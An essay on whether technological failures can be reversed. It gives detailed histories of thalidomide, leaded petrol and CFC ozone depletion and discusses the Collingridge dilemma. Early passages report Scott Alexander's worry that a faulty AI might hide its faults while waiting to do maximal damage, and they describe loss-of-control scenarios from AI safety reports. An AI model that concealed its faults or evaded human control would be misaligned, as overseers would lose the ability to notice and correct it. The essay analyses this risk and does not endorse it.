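# Reversibility of Technological Failures and the Risk from Advanced AI

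## The question: can a harmful technology be taken back?

A technological failure is reversible to the extent that people can stop the harm and repair the damage already done. Over the past century, governments and manufacturers have withdrawn several products that proved dangerous after they had spread around the world. Examples include petrol with added lead, a metal that damages the nervous system; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer; and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how far these cases apply to an AI system that goes badly wrong. Some take them as evidence that societies can survive their mistakes and learn from them. Others reply that a sufficiently capable AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

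In 2023, the essayist Scott Alexander listed leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide, along with crashed aeroplanes and exploded rockets, as technological bets that went badly, and wrote that society "(mostly) recovered from all of these". He thought a world that invents fuels, refrigerants and medicines, and sometimes does harm with them, was vastly better than one that never tries. He made an exception for AI. When a faulty aeroplane crashes, everyone knows that something was wrong with it. Alexander feared that a faulty AI might instead pretend to work well while it waited for a chance to do the most damage, and that this might go undetected until millions of faulty systems were in use.

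Alexander was answering *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Aaronson warned that opponents of a technology can also do harm, as he believed opponents of nuclear power had done by blocking it. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, and read the post as aimed mainly at people who would ban chatbots for spreading misinformation. But Aaronson said he disagreed, for now, with everyone who wanted to shut the technology down, including those who expected it to destroy all life on earth.

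Aaronson advised waiting for evidence. ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody, and he asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until its concrete harm reached even 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that if critics called every rude or mistaken chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the serious problems arrived. Waiting is a sensible rule only when harm appears early and ends once people act on it, so it matters a lot what Alexander counts as "recovered".

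### What recovery consists of

To recover from a harmful technology, people have to establish that it does harm (noticing), end the source of the harm (stopping), and restore what it damaged (repair). Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned about the health effects of leaded petrol at a hearing in the United States in 1925. The phase-out did not begin until the 1970s.

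Learning from a failure is different from recovering from it, though the two are easy to confuse. A society can learn a great deal from damage that it never repairs, and the people who benefit from the lesson are usually not the people who were harmed. But learning does require that someone be able to try again after the failure and apply the lesson.

Irreversible harm, meaning harm that people lack the resources to repair or could not repair for many human lifetimes, can therefore still leave a second chance, and it often does. Every fatal accident is irreversible for the person who dies in it, but engineers have still made the next machine safer. The worry about AI is that a failure could leave nobody able to do so. Societies have survived irreversible harm on a smaller scale, but that does not settle whether they would survive such a failure.

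### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness as well. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug reached 46 countries under various names, that advertisements called it completely safe, and that physicians received free samples to give to patients. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* says the marketing in Germany deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take it without risk.

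Doctors took about four years to notice that thalidomide was causing birth defects, although signs of trouble appeared much earlier. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* places the first documented case of phocomelia after exposure to the drug in 1956, before its main launch. Phocomelia is a condition in which the long bones of a limb are missing or very short, so that the hand or foot joins the body almost directly. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* records more reports of malformed newborns in 1959. Doctors who saw these babies around 1960 had no obvious reason to blame a sleeping pill. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, they considered heredity, pollution and radiation from nuclear experiments until the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the malformations to the drug in November 1961.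 William McBride in Australia reached the same conclusion independently.

The delay came partly from how thalidomide acts. It damages an embryo only if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so women who took it at other times could have healthy babies, which made the pattern harder to see. Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to it than rabbits or monkeys, and nobody had yet shown that species could differ so much in their response to a drug. The manufacturer, Grünenthal, may also have contributed to the delay. Some people denied early on that the birth defects were linked to thalidomide, and Vargesson reports that people still dispute what tests the company ran and when it learned of the danger.

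Stopping sales was quick by comparison. Distributors withdrew the drug in Britain in the same month as Lenz's warning, and it was off the market in most of the world by 1962. Other sedatives were available, and no one had to rebuild anything to do without this one. The drug's activity also fades quickly, which helps explain why the wave of new cases ended once sales stopped.

The case fails on repair, because the harm could not be undone. Vargesson puts the number of children with severe birth defects at over 10,000. *Socio-historical analysis* gives a figure of 3,000 for the limb malformations that doctors reported worldwide over five years. The number of miscarriages is unknown. As many as 40% of the babies with severe damage died in infancy, and those who lived grew up with missing or shortened limbs, often with damage to the eyes, ears, heart or kidneys too. Many now have osteoarthritis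 and coronary disease earlier than other people. Some received compensation from the drug's distributors, which can make their lives easier but cannot restore their limbs. Grünenthal offered an apology of sorts in 2012 without admitting liability.

The same drug also did reversible harm. The physician Leslie Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients on long courses of thalidomide who had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities and cramps at night. Their symptoms subsided when they stopped taking it. Whether withdrawing a product reverses any of its harm can therefore depend as much on who was harmed, and at what stage of life, as on the product itself.

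Governments tightened their drug laws after the disaster. In October 1962 the United States Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe before they could sell it, and Britain followed with the Medicines Act of 1968. Congress acted although the United States had never licensed thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration, had resisted pressure to approve it because of reports of nerve damage and the lack of evidence about its effects in pregnancy. Her later articles became a foundation of modern drug testing, which uses several animal species as well as laboratory tests on cells and tissue. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for the cancer multiple myeloma and for complications of leprosy, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, however, some leprosy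 patients who had not been told of the danger shared their tablets with other people, and a new generation of children has the same injuries.

So "mostly recovered" is a fair description of society but not of the survivors. The case also counts against a supporting claim Alexander makes, that all technologies other than AI fail in "predictable and limited ways". Thalidomide's failure was limited, but hardly anyone predicted it, and tests on mice were falsely reassuring. It stayed limited because doctors, firms and regulators could act as soon as the link to birth defects was clear.

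### The Collingridge dilemma

Withdrawing thalidomide was easy because so little had come to depend on it. Withdrawing a technology is often harder, for reasons David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is usually called the Collingridge dilemma. As people, firms and infrastructure come to rely on a technology, withdrawing it becomes harder, a process called entrenchment.

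Collingridge meant this as a problem to work on. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake, and he wanted people to consider that cost when choosing technologies. A forgiving technology is one where they can find and fix a mistake quickly, and where the mistake costs little more than the correct choice would have. Long lead times, very large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure all make a technology less forgiving. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, among other projects. He recommended proceeding in small steps and keeping alternatives open, even if that meant losing some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling approve of this advice but think Collingridge paid too little attention to politics, because he wanted the people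 a technology affects to have a say but did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail against powerful firms and ministries.

Later experience has been better than the starkest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, and tries to identify which ones. Some new technologies pose familiar dangers. If a technology burns fuel or emits a known pollutant, regulators can foresee the harm from ordinary chemistry, and the rules tend to catch up even if millions of polluting cars reach the road first. The dangers of civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to calculate, but a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment, install several layers of protection and learn from minor failures before a major one happens.

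The article's hard cases include products found to cause harm through a previously unknown mechanism after they are already in wide use, such as CFCs. They also include technologies so broad and ill-defined that regulators struggle to say what they are regulating, such as artificial intelligence. The article qualifies its optimism by counting regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

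*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's reasoning to AI. It argues that because developers continuously deploy AI in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes sectors, people may recognise the bad effects only after significant harm. Earlier technologies raised the same worry about entrenchment. Alexander's worry goes further because it challenges Collingridge's assumptions that experience would eventually reveal the harm and that control, however expensive, would usually remain possible. An AI system could hide its faults, and people would lose control of a system they could not switch off.

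### The terms of the AI debate

In this debate, superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. A system can be misaligned in small ways that its developers find and correct, in which case all three steps of recovery are possible.

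Loss of control is the more serious condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, refers to systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The difference matters for reversibility because people who see no clear path at the time might find one later, whereas under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, even the best path is extremely costly or does not exist.

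According to the February report, an AI system could bring about such a situation only if it had both the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. The report judged that systems at the time showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at the level required for loss of control, and it found that experts disagreed widely about how likely that outcome was. The Singapore document adds that humans could also cause a loss of control on purpose by releasing highly autonomous systems.

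Of the three steps, stopping is the main one that fails when people lose control of an AI. Noticing fails when misalignment is hidden, and this could lead to loss of control, since people do not restrain a system they believe is working. Some writers conclude that people have to succeed on the first critical try, which is the first time an AI could disempower them if it chose to, so that they must rely on its motives.

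### What to ask of each case

Comparing a sedative, a fuel additive and an AI system is useful only if we ask the same questions about each. How long did people take to notice the harm, and how much of it built up in the meantime? A four-year delay matters less for a product with a few thousand users than for one that half the world adopts in its first year.

Whether a harmful technology can be taken back depends partly on who could stop it. A handful of companies and health ministries could end the sale of thalidomide, and Kelsey's office could keep it off the US market by refusing to approve it. When many countries make a product, or anyone can copy it, stopping it requires the agreement of people who may gain by refusing.

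Whether the harm ends when its source is removed depends on how long the harmful agent lasts, whether it spreads or reproduces by itself, and whether the victims can heal.

Collingridge thought competition between firms or nations makes a harmful technology harder to correct, because it narrows the range of options anyone will consider. He also named the dogmatism of experts who serve the organisations that commission them. The obstacles he had in mind were people and institutions with something to lose. An AI system of the kind Alexander described would itself be an obstacle, because it would act to hide its faults.

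## Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in February 1923 and remained on sale somewhere in the world until July 2021. It was harder to withdraw than thalidomide because the lead additive was cheap and effective, nearly all US petrol contained it within a few years, and the firms that sold it also paid for most of the research into its safety.

### Why General Motors chose lead

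A petrol engine knocks when the fuel in its cylinders ignites too early or too abruptly. The surge of pressure shakes the car, wastes power and can damage the engine. Compressing the fuel harder gets more work out of it but also makes knocking worse, so in the 1910s knocking limited how powerful and efficient a car could be.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM) who later developed CFC refrigerants, spent about five years looking for a remedy for engine knock. According to The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* (2023), he first tried iodine because his superior, Charles Kettering, thought that dyeing the fuel red might help. Iodine reduced knock slightly, but not because of its colour. A selenium compound worked better but corroded the spark plugs. Midgley then found that heavier elements tended to work best, so he tried lead.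 On 9 December 1921 his team found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would stop the knock in a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny.

Midgley had other remedies for knock besides lead. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on company letters and memos, shows that petrol with 10 to 20% ethanol resisted knock equally well, and that some two dozen other industrial countries already used such blends. Oil companies were also selling blends with benzene. Midgley called alcohol the fuel of the future in a laboratory memo. But lead promised more profit. In March 1923 he calculated that GM could capture 20% of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) adds that GM could not have patented ethanol.

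Ethanol does not seem to have been too expensive to use. Ford, a competitor of GM, reported that it cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. A gallon of 10% blend would therefore have contained one or two cents' worth of ethanol, which would have replaced some of the petrol. Midgley nevertheless told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material known to science. A toxicology textbook repeated a version of this claim as late as 1986.

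GM originally saw lead partly as a stopgap. Many people in the early 1920s expected oil to run out within about 25 years, and GM wanted high-compression engines on the road by then so that drivers could switch to alcohol. Oil companies found large new reserves later in the decade, and leaded petrol stayed in use for half a century.

### The warnings of the 1920s

In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the product was dangerous. He proposed relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service,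 asked the chemical company DuPont about the risk, Midgley replied that the firms had considered it seriously but had no experimental results.

So the officials waited for evidence of harm, much as Aaronson would later advise for chatbots. Waiting did not work well with lead, because low doses cause no symptom that a doctor would readily connect with petrol.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. At first the contract only kept the work out of the newspapers while it was in progress. By August 1924 a revised version required the Bureau to have any paper approved before publication by the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had just formed to sell the additive. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters in case a journalist saw them.

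Two months later, between 26 and 30 October 1924, the additive killed five of the 49 workers making it at a Standard Oil plant near Elizabeth, New Jersey. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Kovarik puts the eventual death toll there at seven, with at least two more deaths at GM's works in Dayton and ten at a DuPont plant. Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning, but he told reporters that the workers had been careless, and he washed his hands in the liquid to show that it was safe.

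New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its findings from animal experiments, in which it called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the experimenters had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate.

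The deaths proved that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to people who handled it, and the companies could respond by making their factories safer. They proved much less about exhaust fumes, which would expose far more people to far smaller amounts. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down an offer to study the additive for GM because the terms gave him too little freedom, was worried mainly about the fumes. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts an April 1925 speech in which he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton said that people could manage conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

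### The 1925 conference

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than a hundred industry representatives, scientists and trade unionists to Washington for a conference. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said the country could not give it up over a possible hazard. The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have found safer additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's remit. The conference ended after one day, though some had expected it to last four or five.

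Even so, the critics seemed to have won. Ethyl announced that it would stop making and selling leaded petrol until scientists had settled the question, and production stopped for more than nine months. Few cars depended on the additive yet, so giving it up for good would have been easiest then.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of university experts and wanted an early answer. Its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 77 drove cars on leaded petrol and 57 worked with it in garages or filling stations. The comparison groups were 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used unleaded petrol, and 61 men from two factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. A committee member used a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which assumed that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine,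 to estimate how much lead the public would breathe. Independent researchers measured street air in the 1960s and found far more lead than he had predicted.

In January 1926 the committee reported that there were no good grounds at present for a ban. It also said that its study was too short and too small to rule out slow poisoning, that wider use might create a greater hazard, and that Congress should fund the Public Health Service to continue the work. Congress never provided the money. The study could not have detected the main harm, because it looked for visible illness in men exposed for about two years, and lead does most of its damage to children's developing brains.

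### Research paid for by the industry

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, took over the research that the committee had wanted the government to fund. He also taught physiology at the University of Cincinnati and ran a laboratory there named after Kettering. For about forty years, most of what doctors knew about low doses of lead came from his group.

Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed some lead from food and water, that the body could get rid of it, that it was harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He gave volunteers measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, and looked for the level at which a physical examination would show symptoms. He put that level at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children. The current US reference level for children is 3.5, a statistical marker for finding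 the most exposed children. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has identified no safe level.

Each of Kehoe's claims had some basis. People do take in lead from food, for instance. But doctors who look only for symptoms they can see will count a child who has lost a few IQ points as healthy. Kehoe also treated the lead he found in ordinary people as natural, when much of it came from industry.

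Henderson had wanted manufacturers to show that a substance was harmless before they sold it widely. Under Kehoe's arrangement, critics had to prove harm, while the industry controlled most of the money and data they needed. Rosner (2026) recalls an example from 1925, when the *American Journal of Public Health* printed an unsigned editorial reporting "complete safety" as far as the public was concerned. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and was secretly a consultant to the additive's makers. The journal apologised 60 years later.

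Researchers outside the industry also came under pressure. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. Kovarik reports that lead industry officials offered him research money, then threatened to sue when he refused it. His research did not continue.

### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered how much lead was in the environment while trying to work out the age of the earth. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, water, clothing and his own hair was contaminating the samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he could see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern lead levels for natural ones.

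In 1965 Patterson published an article reporting that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He said that people were suffering chronic harm and that Kehoe's threshold had no evidence behind it. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, thought it badly mistaken but told the journal to print it so that its conclusions could be "faced and demolished". Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that lead had risen sharply since the industrial revolution. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job after members of the institute's board who worked for oil companies complained to his dean.

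Patterson had shown that people's exposure to lead was unnatural, but not what low doses did to them. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman measured the effects in schoolchildren. Lead in the blood mainly reflects recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth, which reflect exposure over a longer period, from about 2,500 primary school pupils. They compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little.

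Their 1979 paper, *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead*, reports that the children with more lead scored significantly lower on an IQ test and on measures of language processing and attention. Teachers' ratings of classroom behaviour also differed markedly. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, the two groups were similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ. None of the 39 other factors the researchers examined could explain the differences, although the comparison could not rule out a factor nobody measured. Researchers in other countries later found the same pattern. Officials cleared Needleman twice, first after a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and again after a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a federal misconduct inquiry in 1991.

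The industry caused only part of the delay. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, laboratories only became widely able to measure such small quantities of lead in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ to 1979. By then the United States had begun to remove lead from petrol.

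### How sales ended

The first push to remove lead from petrol came from a law about other pollutants, the Clean Air Act of 1970. It required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90%. GM thought the best way to do this was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that breaks these gases down on a platinum surface. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel. GM had launched leaded petrol but had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it now had a commercial reason to get rid of leaded fuel.

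In February 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed a reduction in lead on health grounds, and said that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who drafted the proposal had trouble finding scientists willing to support it in public. Ethyl sued, and in late 1974 a panel of judges threw out the rules as arbitrary. The full court reversed that decision in 1976 and held that the EPA could act as a precaution, without proof that anyone had been harmed, a standard much closer to Henderson's rule than to Kehoe's.

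In 1973 an average gallon of US petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead. The limit fell in stages to 0.1 grams per gallon in January 1986. Older cars could keep running on leaded fuel while drivers replaced them. Leaded fuel still made up 40% of sales in 1985. The United States banned it for road vehicles on 1 January 1996.

Over the same period, average blood lead in children under six fell 78%, from 16.5 µg/dL when unleaded pumps began to appear in the mid-1970s to 3.6 µg/dL by 1996. Removing lead from petrol very probably caused most of this fall. Other countries acted at different times, and in each, blood lead rose and fell with the amount of lead in petrol.

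Poorer countries generally phased out leaded petrol later. The World Bank called for a worldwide phase-out in 1996, estimating that savings on health care would be more than ten times the cost of switching. In 2001 it agreed a plan with 25 African countries, and the United Nations Environment Programme led a campaign from 2002 to persuade the remaining governments. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles, in July 2021. If Henderson's statements to the newspapers in October 1924 count as the first prominent public warning, the US ban came 71 years later and sales ended worldwide after nearly 97.

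Many small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel. The EPA formally found in October 2023 that their lead emissions endanger public health, and US regulators and the aviation industry aim to replace the fuel by the end of 2030. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, a 2022 review, calls for action there too.

### What could not be repaired

Removing lead from petrol protected children born afterwards, as the decline in blood lead shows, but did little for those already affected. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead exposure in early childhood, an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each.

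To reach these figures, the researchers first estimated each generation's blood lead levels in early childhood, using national surveys that tested 11,616 children between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so for 1940 to 1975 they inferred blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol people bought. They then applied an earlier estimate, pooled from studies in several countries, of how many IQ points a child loses at each level of exposure.

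The total number of IQ points lost is uncertain, and the study gives no margin of error for it, though it does for the number of people exposed. The figures for people born before 1976 assume that the relationship between petrol lead and blood lead was the same as in later years. The estimate also includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source for most of the period. Some errors probably make the total too low, since a single blood test misses much of the lead a child absorbs over several years. The average loss of 2.6 points would be hard to notice in any one person, but exposure was uneven. Black children had considerably more lead in their blood than white children in the late 1970s, and the most heavily exposed children lost an estimated 7.4 points.

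The researchers expect the total to fall to 709 million points by 2030, mainly because exposed people are dying. No treatment restores the lost ability. In remarks published by Duke University, Reuben contrasted lead exposure with a torn shoulder that heals and leaves the patient fine.

Estimates of other harms are rougher. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA study which estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 people a year before the US phase-out. In 2024 the three researchers who produced the IQ estimate applied a similar method to mental illness and attributed about 151 million excess cases of mental disorder in the United States to childhood lead exposure. That figure depends on lead causing the psychiatric symptoms associated with it, which is less well established than its effect on IQ. Lead may also have effects in old age. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention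 Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, published in 2026, cites a conference abstract that links airborne lead in 1960–74 to memory problems half a century later, but an abstract is weak evidence.

Much of the lead from petrol is still in the environment because lead does not break down. It remains in city soil, where children can swallow it and wind can lift it back into the air. In 2021 researchers who analysed airborne particles in London attributed up to 40% of the lead in them to petrol, more than twenty years after Britain stopped general sales of leaded fuel. The amounts are now much smaller than in the 1980s. People can remove or cover contaminated soil in a garden or playground, but not across every city where cars burned leaded petrol.

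### Did the system correct itself?

There is a reasonable case that society successfully corrected the failure of leaded petrol. Scientists with little power overturned the views of a rich industry, a court allowed regulators to act before the proof was complete, and children today have much less lead in their blood than their parents had. Every country eventually stopped selling the fuel for cars, including many that could have gained a little by continuing to sell it.

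Changing Lanes takes the less forgiving view that the harm was preventable and the critics should have been heeded. This fits the events of the 1920s better, although nobody at the time could have shown that low doses reduced children's IQ. Henderson and Hamilton foresaw slow, widespread poisoning, but they were asking the government to act on a well-founded suspicion. The committee's decision to allow sales while research continued was defensible on the evidence it had. Leaving that research to Ethyl was much harder to defend, because regular independent measurements of street air would probably have exposed the error in the committee's estimate well before the 1960s.

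The correction also owed a lot to luck. Patterson was studying meteorites, and the catalytic converter was meant for other pollutants. People also forgot what they had learned. When the EPA's rules went to court in 1974, none of the lawyers knew that cities and states had banned leaded petrol fifty years earlier.

People could respond this slowly and still correct the mistake because lead never took away their ability to stop using it. Changing Lanes makes a similar distinction about AI. It compares AI systems that do harm because their makers were careless, such as a recruitment program biased against women, to leaded petrol. It compares an AI that surpasses humans and does not value human life to mustard gas, which it says is best never made.

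The delay still did great harm. McFarland and colleagues count roughly 170 million Americans who had high blood lead in early childhood. About 120 million of them were born between 1951 and 1980, at least 25 years after Ethyl took the product off the market and then put it back.

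## CFC refrigerants and the ozone layer

CFCs thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The ozone layer is probably the best example of recovery from a global technological failure. Governments ended nearly all CFC production, and the layer is slowly growing back. Full recovery over Antarctica will take until about the 2070s, and it is possible only because scientists recognised the danger before most of the damage had happened.

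### A safer refrigerant

Household refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and methyl chloride smells so faint that people could breathe a dangerous amount without noticing. Methyl chloride leaks killed several people in Chicago in 1928 and 1929. GM, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley to find a safer refrigerant. He had already developed leaded petrol for the company. He and the chemists Albert Henne and Robert McNary settled on CFC-12, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

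This demonstration was more honest than the one in which he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, because CFCs hardly react with anything and so are safe for the people who use them. Manufacturers put them in spray cans, air conditioners, insulating foam and cleaning solvents, and by 1974 were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12. As The New York Times observes, CFCs seemed a brilliant idea at the time. Experts had warned about leaded petrol before most drivers used it, but nobody gave a comparable warning about CFCs for more than forty years.

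### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. It forms in the stratosphere, the layer of air from roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, when ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules:

- O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O
- O + O₂ → O₃

CFCs drift around the lower atmosphere for decades because rain does not wash them out and nothing there breaks them down. Some eventually rise above most of the ozone, where stronger ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. For CFC-11 the reaction is:

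- CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The free chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from ozone and gives it up again:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. It stops when it ends up in a more stable compound, usually hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). These two "reservoir" compounds hold most of the chlorine in the stratosphere, and neither destroys ozone.

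### Why the hole forms over Antarctica in spring

The cycle above works best about 40 kilometres up, where free oxygen atoms are plentiful, but most ozone lies much lower. Over Antarctica, a different set of reactions that depends on extreme cold destroys ozone at these lower altitudes.

During the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the air over the continent. The trapped air cools below about −78 °C, cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two reservoir compounds react with each other:

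- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and many of them sink. This removes the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again. When the sun returns in August and September, its light splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone and form large amounts of ClO. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, but two ClO molecules can combine and let sunlight release the chlorine:

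- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂
- 2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

Each cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules. Within about six weeks, these reactions can remove nearly all the ozone at altitudes between about 14 and 20 kilometres. The vortex breaks up later in spring, and air richer in ozone flows in from outside. The Arctic usually loses less ozone because its winter stratosphere is warmer and its vortex less stable.

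The ozone "hole" is a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* defines it as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. Scientists had never observed levels below 220 before 1979. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

### The prediction of 1974

The British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 throughout the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, using a very sensitive detector he had invented. He wrote in 1973 that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", which was true of breathing them at those concentrations. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered where the CFCs would end up. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher who had just joined his group, looked for a process that would remove the gases from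 the lower atmosphere and found none.

In June 1974 Molina and Rowland reported in *Nature* their calculations that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level, and that their chlorine would destroy ozone. Less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The argument was theoretical, since no instrument had yet detected any loss of ozone.

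The industry disputed the theory and asked for proof before regulation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The manufacturers behaved better than the lead industry had, because they paid for research without controlling it the way Ethyl had controlled Kehoe's. But DuPont did not specify how much evidence would be enough, and it continued to oppose strict limits for more than a decade.

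Even so, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Spray cans were easy to change because other propellants were available and many customers had already stopped buying cans that contained CFCs. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s they had offset much of the reduction.

Meanwhile the scientific case seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. It raised the figure to 16.5% in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and between 2 and 4% in 1984. None of the models behind these estimates included the reactions on polar clouds, so none predicted the ozone loss already happening over Antarctica. An official relying on the estimates might reasonably have concluded that the problem could wait.

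### The hole that the models missed

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1957. Jonathan Shanklin was working through a backlog of readings and hoped to show visitors at an open day that ozone had not changed, but he found a large drop in the spring readings. He, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner waited until a second instrument confirmed the drop, then reported in *Nature* in May 1985 that average October ozone over Halley had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to under 200. They suggested chlorine as the cause.

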